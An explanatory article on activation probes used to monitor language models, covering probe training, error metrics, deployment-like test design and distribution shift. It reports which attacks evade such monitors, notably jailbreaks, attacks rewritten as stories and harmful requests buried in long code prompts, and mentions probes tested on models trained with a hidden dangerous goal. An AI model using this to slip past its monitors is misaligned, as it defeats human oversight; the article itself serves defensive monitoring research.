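# Robustness of activation probes under distribution shift at deployment

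## What an activation probe is and how deployment differs from research data

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for some property of the text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. The language model stays unchanged. AI companies use probes to monitor their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in Gemini, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guards Anthropic's Claude.

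A probe takes little effort to train and can look nearly perfect on the examples its developer collected. But a public service's traffic includes texts that are far longer and messier than those examples, and some come from people trying to evade the monitor. On this traffic, the same probe may miss attacks or raise thousands of false alarms.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, usually giving a common word its own token and splitting a rare word into several. Google's open Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Their tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and it can represent any string, including misspelt words, because it can fall back on bytes.

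The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model, each vector has 5,376 entries and passes through 62 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. In text, attention only uses the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the word "exploit" depends on that word and everything before it, but on nothing after it. The model scores every token in its vocabulary using the last layer's output, then picks the next token based on those scores.

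A prompt of 1,000 tokens thus produces 62,000 activations, or about 333 million numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, but training pushes the model to represent whatever helps it predict text. The purpose of a request helps a good deal, so a simple formula could plausibly recover that purpose from the activations.

### Training a linear probe

The simplest such formula is a weighted sum. A linear probe has one weight for each of the d entries of an activation x, and a constant b. Its raw score, the logit, is

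z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the logit measures how far x lies along it. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a number p between 0 and 1, used as the probability that the text is harmful. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12.

To find w and b, a developer collects texts, labels each one y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is harmless, runs them through the language model and stores the activations. An optimiser then looks for the weights with the lowest average cross-entropy loss:

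loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A text with a logit of 2 has a loss of 0.13 if it is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless, because in the second case the probe was confidently wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)x, so each training step moves w towards the activations of harmful texts and away from those of harmless texts, weighting each text by the error in its predicted probability. The loss is also convex in w and b, so any local minimum the optimiser finds is a global minimum.

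Developers differ in how many examples and layers they use in this procedure. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the requirement for a linear probe at tens to hundreds of labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. Kramár and colleagues take x from one layer in the middle of Gemini, whereas Cunningham, Wei and colleagues concatenate the activations of all layers of Claude into one long vector. Because each label applies to a whole text but each activation to a single token, every developer also needs a pooling rule, such as the mean, to combine the token scores into one.

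### Counting errors

A score becomes a decision through a threshold: the system flags every text that scores above it, and may then refuse the request or pass it on for a closer look. Suppose that a developer tests a probe on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

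The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that the probe misses, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Equivalently, the probe has a detection rate of 90% at an FPR of 1%. A higher threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. Neither rate depends on how common harmful texts are, but the share of flagged texts that are harmless does. In the table, 100 of the 190 flagged texts are harmless, and that share would be higher if harmful texts were rarer.

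A third measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so a perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. For example, if three harmful texts have logits of 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and three harmless ones have logits of 0.5, −1.2 and −2.0, the harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

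AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can overstate how well they perform at low false positive rates (FPRs). Suppose 1% of harmless texts score above every harmful text and the other 99% score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.99, yet at an FPR of 0.1% the probe detects nothing, because the threshold lies among the high-scoring harmless texts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues regard ordinary AUROC as unreliable at low FPRs for this kind of reason. They replace it with a version that spaces the FPR logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, which gives much more weight to the low end of the range.

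All of these numbers describe the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Training can produce any direction that separates the two labels in the training set, including one that reflects an accidental difference between the examples. If all the harmful examples are blunt commands and all the harmless ones are polite questions, the probe may measure politeness instead of harmfulness. The shift is hard to avoid in practice because, as *Coverage, Not Difficulty* notes, the training data for probes is almost always synthetic.

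A shift can harm a probe by scrambling the order of its scores, which lowers the AUROC. It can also move all the scores together without changing their order, which a developer who watches only the AUROC would not notice. For example, adding 1 to each of the six logits above leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but a threshold of 0.6, which flagged none of the three harmless texts before, now flags one of them.

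### From diagnosis to monitoring

The name "probe" comes from research unrelated to misuse. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what the layers of an image-recognition network contribute. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's features without letting the classifiers influence the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

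A later layer cannot contain more information about a photograph than the photograph does, so Alain and Bengio explain that result by saying that a network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the picture file's raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture. A probe therefore tests whether a property is easy to read off at a given layer, and a failed probe does not prove that the model has no information about the property.

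Researchers later moved from using probes for diagnosis to using them for safety. In a post on "defection probes", Anthropic tested probes on models that its researchers had trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal when a certain trigger appeared. The researchers trained the probes on generic contrasts, such as the question whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. This data contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour, but the probes still predicted that behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Because Anthropic had planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show how well probes would find goals that nobody planted.

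Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then trained probes to recognise harmful requests from users. This use demands considerably more of a probe. Alain and Bengio needed only an average over a fixed set of images, so a few wrong classifications did no harm. A monitor acts on each classification separately, and the texts it classifies come from whoever uses the service.

### Why probes are cheap

A developer could have a second language model read every conversation instead of using a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service, and Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost. A probe avoids nearly all of this expense because it reads activations that the language model has to compute anyway to answer, and that are normally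 "used, then discarded" (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*).

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the computation needed to run a probe with that needed to run a separate classifier. For every token, a probe on all layers multiplies each entry of each activation by a weight and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per entry, or 2Ld per token for a model with L layers of width d. For Gemma 3 27B they take L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives 376,832 operations. Their separate classifier is Gemma 3 4B, and they assume it uses two operations per parameter for each token. The Gemma Team counts 675 million parameters in that model's token embedding table and 3,209 million in the rest of its language part, which gives about 7.8 billion operations. On these figures, the classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

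This example gives the wrong layer count and width for Gemma 3 27B. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), Google's guide to the model, and the model's configuration file on Hugging Face both list 62 layers of width 5,376. Forty-six layers is the depth of the older Gemma 2 27B, which has a width of 4,608 according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face. The 4,096 figure matches neither width. It equals the combined size of the 32 attention heads in either model, at 128 entries each, which may be where it came from.

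With the published values, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations per token. The small model then needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, instead of 21,000 times, so the argument still holds. By the same rule of thumb, Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds about 0.001% to the model's computation.

Probes also save time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observe that when the text being checked is the model's own answer, a probe can score it while the model is still generating, whereas a separate classifier finishes later because it needs at least one forward pass of its own.

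The saving has a drawback, because a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) contrasts probes with text-only classifiers, which a company can carry over from one model to the next far more easily.

### What changes at deployment

Research datasets tend to have balanced classes. Duan built each probe from at most 1,000 examples, with equal numbers of both classes where possible, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The inputs to a deployed probe differ from such datasets in at least six ways.

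- Length: inputs run from a single line to the roughly one million tokens that Gemini accepts, and a harmful request may take up only a few words of them.
- Volume and rarity of harm: a large service handles millions of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, so even a tiny FPR means many false alarms.
- Surface noise: people misspell words and paste in broken text, and each such slip changes the tokens and with them the activations.
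- Conversation: users write in turns, and an attacker can open with innocent questions and reveal the real purpose only several messages later.
- Adversaries: some users write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful help despite its safeguards, and keep revising them until one works.
- Updates to the model itself: a company may compress its model to a lower numerical precision (quantization) or train it further (fine-tuning) while the probe stays as it was.

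Activations can change slightly even without an update. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, traces these changes to how many requests the hardware processes together and the number format it uses. Larger changes can also happen at the same time. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) considers an organisation that applies a monitor from an openly accessible model to a different model, on private data that it cannot share.

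## Building a test that resembles deployment

A developer who knows how traffic will differ from the training data can build a test set for each difference. It is better to do this before training a probe, because someone who writes the test afterwards already knows which inputs the probe handles well. Kramár and colleagues organised their evaluation for Gemini around such differences. They restricted it to requests for help with cyberattacks, because harmful requests of this kind closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. They measured nine error rates rather than a single score: four false positive rates on harmless prompts and five false negative rates on attacks.

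### The nine error rates

| Rate | Dataset | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | Ordinary short prompts | Coding and chat traffic without personal data, plus prompts from Gemini's own training | Training, validation, test |
| FPR | Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions that experts selected and labelled | Training, test |
| FPR | Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious | Training, test |
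| FPR | Long ordinary prompts | Harmless coding requests joined to whole code repositories | Test only |
| FNR | Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens that experts selected and labelled | Training, validation, test |
| FNR | Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious | Training, test |
| FNR | Long attacks | Harmful requests joined to code repositories | Test only |
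| FNR | Known jailbreaks | Short attacks after treatment with published jailbreak methods | Test only |
| FNR | Automated red teaming | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | Test only |

A hard negative is a harmless text that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A probe that responds only to security vocabulary would flag that question. Testing on ordinary traffic would hardly reveal this fault, because few ordinary prompts mention security.

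The multi-turn hard negatives serve the same purpose for conversations. A probe that flagged every long discussion of security would catch all the multi-turn attacks, and only similar harmless conversations can reveal its false positives. The test also includes a harmless counterpart to the long attacks, but it has no harmless requests with a jailbreak attached and no harmless stories about hackers. A probe that flagged odd suffixes or fiction would therefore do well on both the jailbreak and story attacks without raising any of the four FPRs.

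### Separate data for training, thresholds and testing

The training data in the table determines the probe's weights. The validation data determines the threshold and which version of the probe to keep, since Kramár and colleagues train each design 100 times from different random starting weights. They use the test data only to measure the resulting probe's performance. No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets.

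They also made the training, validation and test portions different in kind. The ordinary traffic for training comes from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing comes from another. The test portion consists entirely of coding prompts, which the validation portion excludes. Validation uses only two of the nine datasets, ordinary short prompts and short attacks.

This arrangement puts the tester in the position of a developer before launch, who must set the threshold without having seen the traffic. If long prompts raise all of a probe's scores, the test will show the resulting false alarms. If the developer chose the threshold using the long test prompts, they would set it higher to fit those scores, and the problem would stay hidden until deployment.

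Strict separation makes it harder to choose the best of the 100 versions, because error on narrow validation data poorly predicts error on the test. For one design, the version with the lowest validation error had a test error of 4.5%, while the best of the 100 reached 2.2%. For another, the chosen version did slightly worse on the test than the version with the median validation error. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help select a version closer to the best.

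The paper's description of its splits is somewhat inconsistent. The overview excludes the multi-turn, long, jailbreak and story datasets from validation, but an appendix lists validation prompts for all four. The same appendix divides the 3,175 training prompts into 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It has no entry for hard negatives, which the overview marks as training data.

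### Long prompts and leaked requests

Few datasets contain labelled attacks of a million tokens, so Kramár and colleagues made their long prompts from short ones. For the harmless set, they took a coding request from the test portion of the ordinary traffic and had Gemini recall related GitHub repositories. They kept those with permissive licences and added their code before or after the request until the prompt nearly filled Gemini's context window, the maximum amount of text the model accepts. The prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, with a limit of 1,040,000.

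They built the long attacks from harmful requests in much the same way. They put the request at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of such a prompt.

Both sets contain the same sort of code, so a probe cannot tell them apart by length or by the presence of code. The developer also knows exactly where the harmful part is. However, every attack in the set is one compact request next to a large amount of harmless material. The test does not measure how a probe would handle a harmful task that an attacker spreads over many files.

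Making new test prompts out of old ones can also leak training data into the test. The pipeline produced 2,147 long attack prompts, but 1,711 of them (about 80%) contained short requests that matched short attacks in the training set. Kramár and colleagues removed these and kept the other 436.

A search for identical prompts would have missed this leak, because a one-line request does not match a prompt that contains the same request inside a million tokens of code. But a probe that had learned to recognise the request might still find it in the code. The test would then measure memory of the request as well as the ability to handle length, and would make the probe look more robust than it is. A developer can prevent this by assigning each original request to training, validation or test before producing long, jailbroken or rewritten versions of it. The jailbreak set follows this rule, since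 it uses only short attacks from the evaluation portion.

Leakage can also occur through a probe's design instead of its weights. Some of the designs in the study come from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. These probes were trained only on short prompts, but the search selected their designs partly on the basis of errors on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues consider the contamination small, because the same designs performed strongly on another model with unrelated data. Even so, the long-prompt results of these designs are weaker evidence of generalisation than those of a design selected without such feedback.

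### Combining nine rates into one number

Choosing a threshold requires a rule for trading the error rates against each other. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted average of the error rates e₁, e₂, …:

weighted error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weight w is 50 for a false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 2 for a false positive rate on hard negatives, and 5 for a false negative rate. These weights favor a monitor that almost never interrupts ordinary users, even if it sometimes flags a security question.

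With the two validation datasets, the formula reduces to (50 × FPR + 5 × FNR)/55. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as each 0.1 percentage point cut from the FPR adds less than 1 point to the FNR. These weights reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and other weights give a different probe in practice. An earlier version of the study used a weight of 1 for FNRs. With that weight, the probe that Kramár and colleagues eventually selected missed 17% of the short attacks instead of 9%. They changed the weight because such miss rates were too high.

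The weighted error on the test data appears in the study as "Test Error", its main measure for ranking classifiers. The printed formula does not reproduce it. The selected probe has FPRs of 0.7% and 1.23% on ordinary prompts and 6.71% and 11.48% on hard negatives, and its five FNRs are 8.58%, 3.03%, 26.25%, 2.41% and 42.46%. The formula gives

(50 × 1.93 + 2 × 18.19 + 5 × 82.73) / (2 × 50 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 5) = 546.5/129 = 4.24%

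where 1.93, 18.19 and 82.73 are the sums of the rates in each group. Kramár and colleagues print 2.64%.

A different calculation does fit. If the rates in each group are first averaged, and each weight then applies once to its group's average, the result is

(50 × 0.965 + 2 × 9.095 + 5 × 16.546) / (50 + 2 + 5) = 149.2/57 = 2.62%

and the remaining difference is within the rounding of the 0.7%. The same calculation reproduces all 16 test errors in the main results, and all 15 in the appendix on the earlier weights, to within rounding. Kramár and colleagues do not describe it, so this explanation is an inference from their numbers.

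The difference matters for anyone who reuses the metric. Under the printed formula, an error on one ordinary dataset counts ten times as much as an equal error on one attack dataset. In the published figures it counts 25 times as much, because each group's weight is split among its datasets, and there are five attack datasets but only two ordinary ones. This changes some rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the study also tested as a classifier, has the second-lowest published error but only the fourth-lowest under the printed formula. If validation used only two datasets, one of each kind, the choice of thresholds is unaffected because both calculations give the same result.

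Either calculation combines nine rates into one number, which hides large differences between them. The selected probe's 2.64% includes a 42% miss rate on attacks rewritten as stories. A developer who expects such attacks needs to see the nine rates separately.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The Gemini test can only reveal weaknesses to shifts that its designers thought of. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a leave-one-dataset-out test, which does not require the developer to predict the shifts. The developer collects datasets from many sources, trains a probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Researchers already use this method elsewhere in machine learning, and Fomin's contribution is to apply it to probes that detect attacks on language models.

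Fomin's collection contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It covers direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user, such as an email. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. After merging two very similar sources, Fomin has 17 datasets to leave out one at a time.

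He compares the result with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, divides the mixture into five parts, and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. No test prompt is in the training set, but every test prompt has neighbours from its own dataset there. With linear probes on four open language models, the two procedures gave these AUROCs:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
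|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation makes all four probes look almost perfect and almost equal. A conventional test set is no more informative if it comes from the same sources as the training data. On the Llama model, the official test portions of six datasets gave an AUROC of 0.997.

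This is partly because of how researchers assemble such collections. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right for those prompts by recognising which dataset they came from. It could learn to classify anything formatted like an Enron email as harmless without learning to detect attacks. The source is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify the dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

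Single-class datasets do not fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin also did not show that recognising the source causes the drop. He found 14 activation features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best of them raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

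Results for individual datasets are less predictable than the averages suggest. On the Llama model, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another when Fomin left them out of training. Detection rates were 91% on AdvBench and 43% on HarmBench, though both contain direct harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, the rate was 99% for the Llama model and 0% for the smaller Qwen model. A developer therefore cannot use the average drop to predict the drop on a new source of traffic.

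The AUROCs in the table also don't separate poor ranking within a dataset from differences in score level between probes. AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Such differences are likely here, because the best threshold ranged from a probability of 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking within a dataset can also be poor. On the datasets with both classes, where AUROC can be computed separately, it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

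*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found a similar drop using 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. The paper studies the effect of typing errors, but it first tests five probe designs on unaltered text. The basic linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation. When whole datasets were held out of training, the five designs had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from over 99% to roughly 80%.

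The damage is clearer in the linear probe's detection rate at an FPR of 1%, which was 97.4% under cross-validation but only 38.9% on the seven left-out datasets that contain both classes. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each of these datasets, so the low rate means that the probe ranked prompts poorly, not just that the scores shifted in level. The two percentages cover different sets of prompts, so they are not exactly comparable. The study is not independent of Fomin's, since he is an author of both, but it extends the finding to probes that combine scores from many tokens.

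A leave-one-dataset-out test is easier when the remaining datasets resemble the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the model's activations, so training on one helps a probe recognise the other. When Fomin removed both from training at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Duplicate prompts also make the test easier, because leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have an exact duplicate in another dataset, and he notes that the gap would probably be wider without duplicates.

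A developer should therefore choose datasets that differ in both attack method and format, and leave out closely related ones together. Retraining a linear probe takes only a few minutes per dataset. This procedure complements a test like Google DeepMind's but cannot replace it. If all the collected datasets consist of short prompts, leaving one out doesn't test the probe on long prompts. The datasets also don't include an attacker who adapts to the probe.

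### How many prompts a test needs

A test set can resemble deployment closely and still be too small to support a conclusion. One attention probe in the Gemini study, a type that learns how much weight to give each token, flagged none of the 812 long ordinary prompts. Its true FPR need not be zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

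p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 812 this is 0.37%. A probe that wrongly flags 3,700 of every million long prompts would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a rate fails when the observed rate is zero. It estimates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size, and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% confidence interval. Kramár and colleagues use it for the language models they test as classifiers. When p is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain.

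By the 3/n approximation, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to establish an FPR below 0.01%. The Gemini test has enough ordinary short prompts for this (33,132). Collecting as many long prompts would cost far more, since the existing 812 already total more than 700 million tokens.

The number of long attacks is less clear. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 in the test set, but nearly all the miss rates they report for long attacks are multiples of 1/231. For example, the selected probe's 3.03% is 7/231, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.06% is 14/231. With 1,718 prompts, the closest possible rates to 6.06% would round to 6.05% and 6.11%. The one clear exception is the 1.34% miss rate for a probe that they trained on long prompts and may have had to test on different ones.

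The 1,718 listed prompts appear to include the leaked ones, because adding the 429 validation prompts gives 2,147, the total before the leaks were removed. Only 436 prompts remained afterwards. That is still more than 231, and the study does not explain the difference.

The smaller number of prompts makes the result much less precise. For 7 misses in 231 prompts, the formula gives a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.2%. With 1,718 prompts and the same miss rate, the interval would run from 2.2% to 3.8%. So a difference of two percentage points between two probes on long attacks could easily be due to chance.

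There are even fewer hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues don't report separate counts for them, but the published rates are consistent with 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. The rates also imply 259 multi-turn attacks, which together with the 61 conversations match the 320 multi-turn prompts in their list and support this reading. Each wrongly flagged conversation therefore raises the FPR by 1.6 percentage points. The selected probe's rate of 11.48% corresponds to 7 of 61, with an interval from about 3% to 19%.

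Test sets are often small when each example takes work to construct. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and based their conclusions on data that differs from the training data. One of their test sets had only 54 examples, from 27 scenarios, so they added another with 742 examples from 371 scenarios.

Examples that share one of those scenarios are also not independent. The effect is larger for the jailbreaks in the Gemini test, where the 17,108 test prompts come from at most 918 short attacks, each of which appears with many different jailbreaks. If a probe fails to recognise one of these attacks, it will probably miss many versions of it. The formula above treats every version as independent evidence, so it gives an interval that is too narrow. A developer can correct for this by repeatedly resampling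 the attacks, keeping all versions of each attack together, and measuring how much the miss rate varies.

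## Choosing training data and layers so that a probe carries over

Once developers have a test that resembles deployment, they need to train a probe that does well on it. The main obstacle is accidental cues in the training data, such as politeness that happens to be more common in harmless examples. Developers can counter these cues by choosing training examples carefully and by limiting which parts of the activations the probe reads.

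### How a probe learns the wrong cue

In an early example, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), showed that such classifiers fail after simple changes to the sentences, such as negation. Bajwa and Poesio cite the explanation that the classifiers may have learned features that correlate with truth in the training data rather than truth itself. For example, a probe might measure how strongly the words in a sentence are associated. It would correctly accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Oslo is the capital of France", but it would also accept "Paris is not the capital of France".

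A little algebra shows why training does not prevent this. Suppose that an activation contains two features: t is +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one, and c is +1 for an urgent tone and −1 for a calm one. A linear probe computes

z = αt + βc + b

If every harmful training text is urgent and every harmless one is calm, t and c are always equal, so the data constrains only the sum α + β, not how it is divided. When gradient descent starts from zero, each weight grows in proportion to the size of its feature in the activation. A feature's contribution to the logit is its weight times its size, so a tone feature three times as large as the harmfulness feature contributes nine times as much (β = 9α). A calm harmful request then gets a logit of α − 9α = −8α, and the probe confidently classifies it as harmless.

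McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their own probe responded to cues of this kind. It was meant to flag conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They tested it on about 100 difficult prompts that they wrote by hand. The probe flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss money laundering described as "responsible", and jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious request.

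### Writing synthetic examples

McKenzie and colleagues had tried to keep such cues out of the training data. When they asked GPT-4o only for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words. So they had it first invent a varied set of situations, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. They discarded messages with a rating between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. They then trained a classifier using only which words each message contained, and removed messages in which words like "minor" or "trivial" made the label easy to predict.

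They trained their probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, including ordinary chatbot conversations, medical records, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools. Most of the test text came from people, whereas all the training text came from GPT-4o. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models that read the text directly.

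That result is less reassuring at the low false positive rates that a deployed monitor needs. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. The test was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from it, as they did from the training data. Since GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's particular idea of "high-stakes". The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

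A small amount of real data helped considerably. Four of the six datasets had a separate development portion, and adding 32 labelled examples from it improved the probes. With more examples, they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B used directly as a classifier. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. However, the real training examples came from the same sources as the test data. The improvement therefore supports collecting examples from one's own traffic, but it does not show that the probe would do better on traffic from somewhere else.

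### How many examples, and of how many kinds

Synthetic examples are cheap, so a developer could generate thousands of them. Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* investigates when this is worthwhile. He trained linear probes to detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and he tested the probes on 14 other datasets totaling 6,462 conversations. Most of the experiments used layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B.

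He varied the number of training examples from 10 to 590 and fitted a curve to the resulting AUROCs:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of examples, L is the starting AUROC, U is the AUROC that the curve approaches, and k is the curve's steepness. At n = m the AUROC is halfway between L and U, so Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. The curve separates how good a probe can become from how quickly it improves as examples are added.

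He then divided each property's training data into kinds, one for each test dataset. For instruction-following, one kind was an unjustified refusal and another was an answer that contradicts a document supplied by the user. For each test dataset, he compared training on its own kind alone, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except its own. These are the results for generated training data, with ranges across the four writing models and medians elsewhere:

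| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with 80 examples | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.60–0.80 |
| AUROC with 590 examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain kept without own kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC on the other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

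A probe needs about the same number of examples to learn a single kind of each property, but the properties differ in how much learning one kind helps with the others. A probe trained on high-stakes conversations with a chatbot can largely recognise high-stakes medical records too. But learning to recognise an unjustified refusal does little to help a probe recognise an answer that contradicts its source, so an instruction probe needs enough examples of each kind.

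A developer can measure this before seeing any traffic. Let T be the AUROC in the last row of the table and K the number of kinds. Checkervarty estimates how many times more examples the mixed set needs than a single kind by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If training on one kind teaches the probe all it needs for the others, T and R are both 1, and if it doesn't help with the others at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction-following, which has six kinds, T was 0.80 with generated conversations, so the formula gives an R of 3.0, while the measured median was 6.3. With real conversations, T was 0.59, and the estimate of 5.1 was close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 datasets with real conversations and 8 of 13 with generated ones.

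T was higher for generated conversations than for real ones on all three properties. For high-stakes situations, it was 0.98 for generated conversations and 0.87 for real ones, and for harmful replies it was 0.86 and 0.75. One likely reason is that conversations written by the same language model resemble each other even when they are meant to be different kinds. A developer who measures T only on synthetic text will therefore tend to underestimate how much variety the probe needs in its training data.

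Adding more examples also cannot make up for using the wrong sort. Checkervarty compared examples generated from a general prompt, which only defines the property, with examples from a detailed prompt, which adds a paragraph about the kinds of conversation in the test. For high-stakes situations, 80 examples from the detailed prompt gave a higher AUROC than 590 from the general one, whichever model wrote them. For harmful replies, the extra paragraph made little difference. The paragraph was unusually accurate because Checkervarty knew how the test datasets were made. A developer who has to guess what the traffic will look like will probably benefit less.

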